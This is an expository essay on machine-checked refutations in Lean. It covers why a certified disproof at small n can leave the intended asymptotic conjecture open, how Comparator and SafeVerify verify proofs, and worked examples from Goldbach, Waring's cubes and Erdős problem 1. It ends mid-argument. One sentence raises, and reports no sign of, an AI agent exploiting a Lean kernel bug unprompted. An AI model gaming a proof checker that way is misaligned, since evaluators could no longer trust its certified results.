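# Machine-checked refutations that leave the asymptotic claim open

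## What a proof checker certifies

A machine-checked refutation is a computer-verifiable proof that a mathematical conjecture is false as written. Even when such a proof is correct, the people who posed the conjecture may learn nothing about what they wanted to know.

Suppose a number theorist conjectures that for every positive integer n there is a prime strictly between n² and n² + n. The conjecture holds for n = 2, 3 and 4: 5 lies between 4 and 6, 11 between 9 and 12, and 17 between 16 and 20. The number theorist cares about how primes spread out among large numbers and hasn't considered n = 1, where the conjecture requires a prime strictly between 1 and 2. No whole number lies there, so the conjecture is false. An automated prover finds this counterexample immediately and writes a proof a few lines long, which a proof checker confirms. The proof gives no information about whether the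 interval contains a prime for every n from 2 on, or for every sufficiently large n.

The prover outputs a certificate, which is a proof or counterexample that a program called the proof checker can verify. This certificate is valid, so further checking will not find a fault in it. It refutes, by proving the negation, the formal statement, which is the conjecture as someone wrote it in a language that a computer can check. The intended question, which is what the number theorist wanted to know, remains open.

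### Lean and its kernel

Of the several languages for writing mathematics in checkable form, Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and definitions and proofs are written in the same language, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026). Its users maintain a common library, Mathlib, which Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Someone stating a conjecture about primes can take the definition of a prime from Mathlib.

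In Lean the invented conjecture looks like this:

```
theorem prime_after_square :
    ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n^2 < p ∧ p < n^2 + n := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ start at 0, so the condition 1 ≤ n is needed to restrict the claim to positive integers. The last word, `sorry`, is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, so people can publish formal statements of open problems.

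Every proof has to pass the kernel, whether it comes from a person, a search program or a language model. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works, describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The refutation of the conjecture above assumes the statement and applies it to n = 1, which satisfies the condition. This gives a prime p with 1 < p and p < 2. No natural number satisfies both inequalities, which is a contradiction. The kernel checks each of these steps against Lean's rules.

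Proofs also rest on axioms, which Lean takes without proof. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the official reference, lists three that ordinary mathematics relies on:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal after a mathematician has grouped them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any collection that has at least one. Lean derives from it, with the help of the other two, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement either holds or has a negation that holds.

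The placeholder `sorry` uses an additional axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, so a reader who lists them and finds `sorryAx` knows that the proof is incomplete, though the gap may be in a lemma in another file.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers encouraged people to write independent checkers, of which there are now 36. Breitner built one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. For refutations like the one at n = 1, the kernel's reliability is a minor worry, because anybody can confirm by hand that there is no integer between 1 and 2.

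### Proving a statement or its negation

Evaluators who give a prover an open conjecture don't know whether it is true, so they usually accept either a proof or a disproof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 open problems in which a model solves a task by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. This format has a clear advantage over asking for a concrete object, such as a graph with some property, because that task is unsolvable if no such object exists, while a false conjecture is still a fair task. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither proof exists.

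The Google DeepMind team behind AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-search agent, wrote each target as an equivalence between the conjecture and a truth value that the agent could set. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) explains that proving the equivalence proves the conjecture if the agent set the value to True and refutes it if the agent set the value to False. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, once used a similar device. It now states a yes-or-no question directly, tags it as a question, and leaves the prover to attempt the statement or its negation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, says this is simpler for outside checking tools to handle.

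This kind of scoring gives a proof and a refutation the same credit, although one can take much more work than the other. A proof of a claim about every n has to cover all of them, but a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The smallest values of n are the easiest to try, so starting with them is a sensible strategy given the task.

Some problems need an answer as well as a proof, for instance the smallest n with a given property. The formal statement then has one gap for the proof and another for the answer. Lean can confirm that a proposed answer leads to a valid proof, but someone has to judge separately whether the answer is mathematically informative.

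### What Comparator and SafeVerify guarantee

In everyday use, a mathematician can trust a proof once Lean's editor marks it as complete. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends further checks for proofs from untrusted sources, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. The strictest check it recommends uses Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean.

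The evaluator writes the formal statement in a trusted "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover returns a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. Comparator builds both files inside a sandbox, which restricts what the code can touch, and exports the results. It then checks that every definition the statement depends on is identical in the two files, checks the axioms, and replays the whole solution through the kernel. According to *Comparator*'s documentation, a solution that passes proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only axioms from a permitted list (normally the standard three), and is accepted by the kernel.

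SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same job. It takes two compiled files, a target and a submission, and replays both through the kernel. According to *SafeVerify*'s documentation, the submission must contain every theorem and definition in the target, with the same name, kind and type. Definitions already complete in the target must keep their content, and the submission may use only the three standard axioms.

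SafeVerify and Comparator seldom give different results. Adamczewski used SafeVerify to check one model's attempts on 492 conjectures, then ran Comparator on the same submissions. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The number of conjectures the model was credited with solving fell from 147 to 144.

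Both guarantees start from the evaluator's own file. The Lean Language Reference lists what a user of Comparator must still take on trust: the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the absence of mistakes in the challenge. Independent kernels and verified checkers have since made the worries about logic and implementation much smaller. They don't reduce the risk of a mistake in the challenge, because even a checker with a perfect kernel would certify a proof of the wrong statement.

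### From a certificate to a solved problem

A certificate solves a problem only if the proof establishes the formal statement and the formal statement expresses the intended question. A machine can check the first condition because the proof and the statement are written in the same formal language. The intended question is not a formal object, so Comparator cannot check whether the statement expresses it. People work out what was intended from the original paper, later remarks by whoever posed the question, and what would count as interesting in the field.

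Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was checked in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives four grounds for accepting it. The first is that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, which they support by noting that Mathlib already contained a statement and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The other three rest on machine checks: the code compiles, the final theorem is exactly the reference statement, and several checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the headline theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

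Vetting is harder when a statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The post also discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One such paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the file proves the conjecture, but a reader who heard only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily have thought it did.

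Proving the formal statement of an established theorem is some evidence that the statement is right, since many faulty versions would be false and so unprovable. The Xena post says the best evidence that a recent formalization of the classification of finite simple groups has the correct statement is that the code proves it. We lack this kind of evidence for an open conjecture because nobody knows whether it should be provable. If the formal statement is refuted, the conjecture may be false in the sense its author cared about, the formalizer may have made a mistake, or the author may have left out a condition too obvious to mention.

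For this reason the maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect by hand every result on a problem they list as open. They also use language models to compare formal statements with their sources. These comparisons can catch errors, but they are judgments about meaning, which a kernel can't check. They also might not have helped the number theorist with the primes, because the Lean version of that conjecture faithfully translates a sentence that doesn't match what its author had in mind.

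### Where the conjectures come from

Much of the evidence on machine-checked refutations comes from three overlapping collections. One is erdosproblems.com, a website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester. It gathers questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. The site listed 652 open problems when Bloom chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* in 2026. Bloom has criticized treating the whole site as a measure of AI progress, because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Some of the problems that AI systems solved were famous, such as the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, but many were obscure until the website revived them. Some entries are not well-posed and contain several candidate questions, and for these Bloom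 picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem.

Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors, currently holds 7,559 formal statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are solved ones, and the rest are supporting material such as tests of definitions. The Erdős problems account for 3,424 of the statements, 827 of them open. These are counts of statements, and a single problem often yields several. An entry gives the conjecture in ordinary mathematical English, subject tags, and a Lean statement that ends in `sorry` if no proof is on file. Reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution before it is added.

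Recording the statement before anyone announces a solution is valuable because nobody can then adjust the statement to fit the proof. In 2026, a formal proof that used a statement already in the repository confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial maps.

The third source is the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database whose entries often include conjectures about their sequences. Volunteer editors approve submissions and filter out ill-defined or contrived ones. The AlphaProof Nexus team started from 2,649 open conjectures in the OEIS and had Google's Gemini model pick 500 that looked non-trivial and suitable for automated proving. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean. After eight exclusions for technical reasons, the remaining 492 make up Adamczewski's *OEIS Open*. Statements about integers and elementary operations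 are comparatively easy to translate without error because they do not depend on long chains of definitions.

The proposer's intent can be harder to recover. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the 492 conjectures, and most of the set has probably received little attention from anyone else. For 47 percent of the conjectures, the OEIS entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. A reviewer may have only the entry's wording to judge whether the proposer of such a conjecture cared about n = 1.

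## Finite exceptions and asymptotic claims

Whether a failure at n = 1 matters depends on which values of n the conjecture covers. In a November 1752 letter to Leonhard Euler, now titled *A Not So Famous Goldbach Conjecture*, Christian Goldbach wrote that there are infinitely many primes of the form a² + 1. In the same letter, he conjectured that every odd number is the sum of a prime and twice a square. The second conjecture is false because 5777 is not such a sum, which can be checked by hand. No check of that kind could refute the first, because even if a² + 1 were composite for a million consecutive values of a, infinitely many later values could still be prime.

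### Claims about n and what refutes them

Let P(n) be a property of a positive integer n, such as being the sum of a prime and twice a square. Let f and g be nonnegative functions of n.

| Claim | In symbols | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| P(n) for all n | ∀ n ≥ 1, P(n) | One n where P fails |
| P(n) for all n from some N on | ∃ N ∀ n ≥ N, P(n) | Infinitely many n where P fails |
| P(n) for almost all n | #{n ≤ x : P(n) fails} / x → 0 as x → ∞ | A set of failures that does not have density zero |
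| P(n) for infinitely many n | ∀ N ∃ n ≥ N, P(n) | A proof that P fails for every n from some point on |
| f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for all n, with C given | ∀ n ≥ 1, f(n) ≤ C·g(n) | One n where the inequality fails |
| f grows no faster than g, up to a constant | ∃ C ∃ N ∀ n ≥ N, f(n) ≤ C·g(n) | For every C, infinitely many n with f(n) > C·g(n) |

In Lean, the same six claims look like this, in the same order:

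```
∀ n ≥ 1, P n
∀ᶠ n in atTop, P n
Tendsto (fun x : ℕ ↦ ({n | 1 ≤ n ∧ n ≤ x ∧ ¬ P n}.ncard : ℝ) / x) atTop (𝓝 0)
∃ᶠ n in atTop, P n
∀ n ≥ 1, f n ≤ C * g n
f =O[atTop] g
```

The symbol `∀ᶠ` reads "eventually", `∃ᶠ` reads "frequently", and `atTop` means that n grows without limit. In the third line, `ncard` counts the elements of a set, so the fraction is the share of the numbers up to x for which P fails. Mathlib contains proofs that a property of natural numbers holds eventually exactly when it has finitely many exceptions, and frequently exactly when infinitely many numbers have it.

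The four claims about P get weaker from top to bottom. If P holds for all n, it holds from some N on; if it holds from some N on, it holds for almost all n; and if it holds for almost all n, it holds for infinitely many. Refuting one claim therefore also refutes the stronger claims above it, but leaves the weaker ones below it open. For example, a counterexample at n = 1 refutes only the claim that P holds for all n.

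Some authors use "almost all" to mean "all but finitely many", which is the eventual claim. In the density sense, it allows infinitely many exceptions, as long as their share of the numbers up to x tends to 0 as x grows. For example, almost all numbers are not perfect squares, since there are only about √x squares up to x. Refuting a claim about almost all n in this sense requires showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, the failures make up at least a fraction δ of the numbers up to x for arbitrarily large x.

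Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open. The version for almost all even numbers is a theorem, and *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (2026) surveys the bounds on the number of exceptions. Perelli and Pintz (2026) report in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers within the set of squares* that the newest bound, due to Pintz and Althöfer, allows at most about X^(7/12) exceptions up to X. A single exception would disprove the conjecture, but the theorem for almost all even numbers would still hold.

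Claims about sums of a prime and a square can be false, open or proved, depending on which integers they cover. Not every positive integer is such a sum, since 1 is smaller than every prime. Not every large integer is one either, because infinitely many squares are exceptions. If m² = p + k² with p prime, then p = (m − k)(m + k), so m − k = 1 and p = 2m − 1. So m² is an exception whenever 2m − 1 is composite, as with 25. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood therefore excluded squares and conjectured that every large non-square is a prime plus a square. Zhao (2026) still treats this as a conjecture in *The exceptional set of a prime and a square*. Davenport and Heilbronn proved the density version, that almost all positive integers are such sums, in 1937, as *Upper bounds on the solutions to n = p + m²* (2010) recounts. Zhao lowers the upper bound on the number of exceptions up to X, including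 squares, to a constant times X^(4/5).

### What checking cases can settle

Many conjectures about whole numbers have the form "P(n) holds for every n", where a program can decide P(n) for any given n in finite time. If such a conjecture is false, a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually refute it.

The same program can't refute an eventual claim. Suppose it has checked every n up to M and found a thousand exceptions. There may be no more, in which case the claim is true with N = M + 1, or there may be infinitely many. Checking up to a larger M leaves both possibilities open. The program can't confirm the claim either, however long it runs without finding an exception.

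Refuting an eventual claim means proving that for every N there is an exception at N or beyond, and this is itself a statement about all N. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, makes a related point about Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In purely logical terms, Vinogradov exhibited one number N with a certain property, so the theorem could pass for a counterexample to the statement that no such N exists. Nobody would describe it that way, because the work lies in handling every n beyond N. (Gowers actually leaves out the word "odd", which a number theorist supplies without thinking. An even number can only be a sum of three primes if one of them is 2, so the sentence as written would include Goldbach's conjecture for all large even numbers.)

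A finite calculation can still be part of a refutation if some argument extends it to infinitely many n. A cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and checking every combination shows that a sum of three cubes can leave any remainder except 4 or 5. Remainders repeat with period 9, so these cases cover all integers, and the two ninths that leave remainder 4 or 5 are not sums of three cubes. This refutes the universal, eventual and density claims.

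A computation can also finish the proof of a universal claim once somebody has proved the eventual claim with an explicit N, since only the cases below N remain. Often N is too large for a computer to check all of those cases, or the proof doesn't give a value for N. *Computational results on sums of a prime with squares or cubes* (Applegate and Pratt, 2026) describes one such gap, in the conjecture that every integer above 14 is the sum of an odd prime and two positive squares. Linnik proved in 1960 that this holds for all sufficiently large integers, and Applegate and Pratt confirmed it for every integer between 14 and 10²⁶.

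The verification up to 10²⁶ began with a direct check that every non-square below 10¹⁴ is an odd prime plus a positive square, apart from 37 exceptions, the largest of which is 21,679. For a larger n, subtracting each of the four largest squares up to n leaves remainders of at most about 8√n, which is below 10¹⁴ for every n up to 10²⁶. At least one of these remainders is a prime plus a square, with one exception that was handled by hand. The numbers between 10²⁶ and Linnik's unspecified threshold are still unchecked. The asymptotic question is therefore settled and only a finite range remains open, whereas a refutation at n = 1 usually leaves the asymptotic question open.

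### How a constant absorbs finite exceptions

Growth claims usually involve an unspecified constant, and changing that constant can remove finitely many exceptions. Suppose f(n) is positive for every n, and f(n) ≥ c·g(n) for every n ≥ N, where c is positive. The inequality can fail only for n below N, so there are finitely many exceptions. At each exception g(n) must be positive, so the ratio f(n)/g(n) is positive. Let c′ be the smallest of c and these ratios. Then c′ is positive, and f(n) ≥ c′·g(n) for every n ≥ 1. This holds at the old exceptions because c′ is at most f(n)/g(n), and everywhere else because c′ is at most c.

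Rosser and Schoenfeld proved in 1962 that π(n), the number of primes up to n, is at least n / log n for every n ≥ 17, where log is the natural logarithm. For n from 2 to 16, the inequality fails only at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. A prover given the inequality as a claim about every n ≥ 2 would refute it at n = 2, where π(n) is 1 and n / log n is about 2.89. The ratio of π(n) to n / log n there is about 0.347, the smallest of the seven, so π(n) ≥ 0.34·n / log n holds for every n ≥ 2. The seven exceptions therefore don't refute the weaker conjecture that *some* positive constant works for every n ≥ 2.

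This is why mathematicians often write "for all n" in a growth claim when they are thinking about large n. Gowers gives an example about normed spaces, which are spaces with a notion of length. Gluskin proved in 1981 that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every n, the distance between some two n-dimensional normed spaces is at least cn, where distance is a standard measure of how much their shapes differ. This distance is always at least 1, so the bound holds automatically for dimensions up to any fixed N if c is at most 1/N, and all the difficulty is in the high dimensions.

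A similar argument works for upper bounds. If f(n) ≤ C·g(n) from N on, let C′ be the largest number among C and the ratios f(n)/g(n) for n below N. Then f(n) ≤ C′·g(n) for every n, provided g(n) is not zero at any exception. If g(n) = 0 and f(n) > 0 for even one n, no constant works.

The logarithm has such a zero at n = 1. Take the claim that there is a constant C with f(n) ≤ C log n for all n ≥ 1. Since log 1 = 0, the right-hand side at n = 1 is 0 for every C, and the claim is false whenever f(1) is positive. The complete refutation in Lean takes a few lines:

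```
theorem no_log_bound (f : ℕ → ℝ) (h : 0 < f 1) :
    ¬ ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → f n ≤ C * Real.log n := by
  rintro ⟨C, hC⟩
  have h1 := hC 1 le_rfl
  simp at h1
  linarith
```

The proof uses only the fact that f(1) is positive, so it applies to both slow-growing and fast-growing functions. Let f(n) be the number of binary digits of n. Then f(1) = 1, and the theorem refutes the logarithmic bound even though f grows logarithmically, since f(n) ≤ 2.89 log n for every n ≥ 2. Now let f(n) = n. Again f(1) = 1 and the theorem refutes the bound, but here the growth claim is also false. The refutation alone therefore doesn't establish whether f grows logarithmically.

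In Lean, the difference between a bound for large n and a bound for every n can be a single symbol. Mathlib defines `f =O[atTop] g` to mean that f is bounded by a constant multiple of g from some point on. With `⊤` in place of `atTop`, the constant has to work for every n, according to an entry on LeanSearch, a search site for Mathlib. For natural numbers, the two are equivalent as long as f is zero wherever g is zero.

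Finite exceptions matter more when the bound is inside an exponent. Mercuri (2026), in *Use of embedded Landau notation*, asked other Lean users about expressions such as n^(1 + O(1/log log n)), which appears in the unit distance problem. Formal Conjectures often handles these by asserting that there is a function e(n), bounded for large n by a constant times 1/log log n, such that f(n) = n^(1 + e(n)) for all sufficiently large n. One reply suggested that the equation could hold for every n, because the bound on e(n) is already restricted to large n. That would make the statement false for the unit distance problem, where f(n) is the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. A single point forms no pairs, so f(1) = 0, but 1^(1 + e(1)) = 1 for any value of e(1).

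If a conjecture specifies its constant, the constant can't be adjusted to accommodate finitely many exceptions, so they refute the claim. Sometimes the constant is the interesting part, as another participant in Mercuri's discussion pointed out, and then an exception may be informative. Often, though, the constant is a round number that somebody chose after looking at a few values.

### Goldbach's claim about odd numbers

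Goldbach claimed in the 1752 letter that any odd number is 2a² + p, where p is prime and a is a whole number, possibly 0. One of his examples is 27 = 2·2² + 19. According to ProofWiki's *Smallest Odd Number not of form 2 a squared plus p*, Moritz Stern and his students refuted the claim in 1856, when they checked the numbers up to 9000 and found the exceptions 5777 and 5993.

For 5777, a can be any whole number from 0 to 53, since 2·54² is already too large. That gives 54 numbers 5777 − 2a² to test. If a is not a multiple of 3, then 2a² leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, as does 5777, so the difference is a multiple of 3. None of these differences is 3 itself, so this rules out 36 of the 54. The other 18 come from a = 0, 3, 6, …, 51. Seven of them end in 5 and are therefore composite. The remaining eleven factor as follows:

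- 5777 = 53 × 109, 5759 = 13 × 443, 5489 = 11 × 499, 5327 = 7 × 761
- 5129 = 23 × 223, 4319 = 7 × 617, 3977 = 41 × 97, 3599 = 59 × 61
- 2249 = 13 × 173, 1727 = 11 × 157, 1169 = 7 × 167

This refutes the conjecture as Goldbach wrote it and, as far as the letter shows, as he meant it, which was for every odd number. An automated prover working from a Lean version would probably never reach 5777, because Mathlib doesn't count 1 as a prime and the formal statement therefore fails at n = 1. In Goldbach's time 1 did count as a prime, so 1 = 2·0² + 1 satisfied the conjecture. The refutation at n = 1 would reflect only a change of convention since 1752.

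The small exceptions also depend on whether a may be 0. Wilson's (2001) OEIS entry, *Odd numbers not of the form p + 2\*k^2, k>0, p prime*, requires a positive square and lists ten exceptions: 1, 3, 17, 137, 227, 977, 1187, 1493, 5777 and 5993. The seven primes on this list are exceptions only because a = 0 is excluded.

The claim that every sufficiently large odd number is a prime plus twice a square appears to be still open. Wilson's entry describes the list of exceptions as "probably finite" and records a 2008 search that found no others up to 2 × 10¹³. Zhao's theorem is about squares rather than twice squares, but the corresponding claim for squares is still a conjecture, so a proof for twice squares would be surprising.

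A heuristic argument gives good reason to expect the list of exceptions to end. Near 5777, a number that is not divisible by 2 or 3 has roughly one chance in three of being prime. If primes behaved like random draws, eighteen such numbers would all be composite about once in 1,500 tries. For about 1,500 odd numbers below 9000, two thirds of the candidates are divisible by 3, so an exception or two in this range is unremarkable. A number of the same kind near one million has about 236 candidates left, each with roughly one chance in five of being prime, and the probability that all of them are composite is below one in 10²². This is strong reason to believe that the list ends, but it is not a proof, because primes are not random draws.

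Hardy and Littlewood had Stern's original tables when they wrote *Partitio numerorum. III* (1922), and they stated several of their conjectures for "every large number". One of these is that every large number is either a cube or the sum of a prime and a positive cube. Applegate and Pratt have since found that exactly 7,058 non-cubes below 10¹² are not the sum of an odd prime and a positive cube, the largest being 78,526,384. These thousands of exceptions would refute a conjecture about every number, but they don't refute the published one, which is only about large numbers.

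### Waring's two questions about cubes

Edward Waring stated in 1770 that every positive integer is the sum of at most nine cubes. The limit cannot be lowered to eight, because 23 needs nine cubes. The only cubes up to 23 are 1 and 8, and the shortest sum is two 8s and seven 1s. The only other number that needs nine is 239, which equals 4³ + 4³ + 3³ + 3³ + 3³ + 3³ + 1 + 1 + 1.

Number theorists write g(3) for the smallest number of cubes that suffices for every positive integer, and G(3) for the smallest number that suffices for every sufficiently large integer. So g(3) = 9, because 23 and 239 need nine cubes and every other positive integer needs at most eight. The value of G(3) is unknown, but it is at least 4, by the argument with remainders modulo 9, and at most 7, by a theorem Linnik proved in 1943.

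The history in Siksek (2015), in *Every integer greater than 454 is the sum of at most seven positive cubes*, gives the following picture:

| Cubes allowed | Largest known exception | Does every larger integer work? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | Yes (Wieferich 1908, corrected by Kempner 1912) |
| 8 | 239 | Yes (Dickson 1939) |
| 7 | 454 | Yes (Siksek 2015) |
| 6 | 8,042 | Conjecture |
| 5 | 1,290,740 | Conjecture |
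| 4 | 7,373,170,279,850 | Conjecture |
| 3 | no largest exception | No |

If somebody formalized the four-cube conjecture, in the bottom half of this table, without the words "sufficiently large", a prover would refute it at n = 5, which needs five cubes, each equal to 1. The last known exception is far larger, at about 7.4 trillion. Even exceptions that large are compatible with the asymptotic claim, which most experts believe.

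The finite part of the seven-cube problem is worth studying as well as G(3), and mathematicians worked on it for more than seventy years after Linnik settled the asymptotic part. Linnik proved that a threshold N exists, but his proof was ineffective, meaning that it gave no value for N. In 1984 McCurley found an explicit threshold, e^(e^13.94), a number with hundreds of thousands of digits. By 2007 Ramaré had lowered it to about 3.72 × 10²²⁷. Working up from small integers, Deshouillers, Hennecart and Landreau had computed that five cubes suffice for every integer from 1,290,741 to 10¹⁶. Ramaré observed that subtracting large cubes one after another extends this to seven cubes for every integer from 455 to about 1.51 × 10³⁴.

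Siksek proved the remaining cases, between 10³⁴ and 10²²⁷, using about 31,000 hours of computing time and an argument that handles whole ranges of integers at once. No case-by-case search could have covered that many integers. The proof established that exactly 17 positive integers are not sums of seven cubes. Jacobi had conjectured the same list in 1851 from a table of the numbers below 12,000.

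## Refutations that settle the asymptotic claim

In 1931, at 18, Paul Erdős posed what he later called "perhaps my first serious problem". Take n different positive integers, none larger than N, and suppose that all 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one, have different sums. Must N be at least some positive constant times 2ⁿ? This is now Erdős problem 1, for which Erdős offered $500, according to Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026), in *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*. A sharper version of the claim can be refuted by hand with four small numbers, but the claim itself stood until 2026.

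### A sharp bound that fails at n = 4

The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ have distinct subset sums because binary expansions are unique. Their largest element is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which suggests the sharp bound N ≥ 2ⁿ⁻¹ for the largest element N of any n-element set of positive integers with this property. This bound holds for n = 1, 2 and 3, but the set {3, 5, 6, 7} refutes it at n = 4. Its sixteen subset sums are all different: 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21. Its largest element is 7, below the bound of 8.

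The same failure occurs for larger n. Doubling every element and then inserting the number 1 gives {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}. Sums that include the 1 are odd and the rest are even, and within each group the sums differ because the original sums did. The new set has five elements and its largest is 14, below the required 16. Each repetition doubles both N and 2ⁿ, so N/2ⁿ stays at 7/16. The sharp bound therefore fails for every n ≥ 4, so restricting it to sufficiently large n would not make it true.

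The sets show only that the constant in Erdős's question cannot be larger than 7/16. This does not settle the question, because 7/16 is still a positive constant.

Let f(n) be the smallest possible N for a set of n elements. The doubling step shows that f(n + 1) ≤ 2f(n), so the ratio f(n)/2ⁿ never increases as n grows. It therefore has a limit, and Erdős was asking whether that limit is positive. Over the following decades mathematicians found sets with lower and lower ratios:

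| n | Largest element | N/2ⁿ | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.500 | Powers of two |
| 4 | 7 | 0.438 | Conway and Guy |
| 8 | 84 | 0.328 | Conway and Guy |
| 10 | 309 | 0.302 | Conway and Guy |
| 12 | 1,159 | 0.283 | Bohman |
| 16 | 17,182 | 0.262 | Bohman |

These figures come from *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (Notik, 2026), which also reports that the Conway–Guy sets are optimal up to n = 10. For large n, Bohman's *A construction for sets of integers with distinct subset sums* got the ratio below 0.22002, the record for nearly thirty years. None of these sets could answer Erdős's question, because a single set, however large, gives one positive ratio, and a smaller constant could still hold.

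### The disproof of Erdős problem 1

A disproof must give, for every positive constant, a set whose ratio N/2ⁿ is below that constant. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found such a disproof in 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom ran a pre-release version on their 68 problems. It shows that for every ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large n for which some set of n elements has distinct subset sums and N ≤ ε·2ⁿ.

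If the conjecture's constant is one millionth, setting ε to half a millionth produces sets that violate the conjecture for arbitrarily large n, so ignoring small sets doesn't help. The same argument works for any other constant. Since f(n)/2ⁿ never increases, the theorem also implies that it tends to 0.

Searching small cases could not have produced this refutation. Dubroff, Fox and Xu had proved that N is at least roughly 0.8·2ⁿ/√n for large n, so a set with N ≤ 2ⁿ/100 must have more than 6,000 elements. Even that set would not rule out any constant below 1/100.

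The model's argument uses linear algebra. It constructs a sequence of n × n matrices with rational entries, where n grows without limit and the determinants tend to 0. The matrices also have properties that allow the model to build large sets with distinct subset sums from them. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in n-dimensional space, and found this version more natural.

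GPT-6 Astra succeeded in two of four attempts. One cost $405 and took 27 hours, and the other cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs are essentially the same. The cheaper one came from the main benchmark run, but they left it out of the published score because it exceeded the $300 limit. Their software didn't stop the attempt in time because it priced the model's work at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones.

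The proof does not show how large n must be for a given ε, though Adamczewski and Bloom expect that a little more work would. Notik reports that Toledo has since made one step of the argument explicit and produced concrete sets. The smallest has 1,701 elements and a ratio of 0.217967, just below Bohman's constant. We still don't know how fast the ratio tends to 0. The best lower bound is a constant times 1/√n.

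The construction has also answered a related question. Erdős and Sárközy asked whether N must be at least a constant times 3ⁿ when no three different subset sums form an arithmetic progression, as 5, 8 and 11 do. *A Negative Answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy Question* (2026) uses base-three expansions to derive the answer "no" from the new sets. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} seems unlikely to lead to a second theorem.

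A refutation by a single counterexample can still have asymptotic content. Erdős problem 74 concerns graphs that become bipartite when a few edges are removed, meaning that two colours are then enough to give the ends of every edge different colours. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that for every function f(n) that tends to infinity, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though the subgraph on any n of its vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each. The counterexample is one function f, but the proof has to show that three colours are enough for every graph that satisfies the condition. The Lean theorem establishes only that such an f exists, while the argument appears to work for f(n) of about log n / log log n.

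### Turning one counterexample into infinitely many

The doubling step is an example of amplification, which turns one counterexample into larger ones. What amplification can refute depends on how it changes the size of the violation. Doubling keeps the ratio at 7/16, which refutes the claim with the fixed constant 1/2 for all large n, but not the claim with an unspecified constant.

An operation that multiplied the ratios of two sets would have answered Erdős's question long ago, since (7/16)ᵏ tends to 0. The obvious candidate is to multiply every element of one set, B, by S + 1, where S is the total of the other set, A, and then combine the result with A. Each subset sum then has the form x + (S + 1)y, where x is a subset sum of A and y is a subset sum of B. Dividing by S + 1 recovers both x and y, so all the sums are different.

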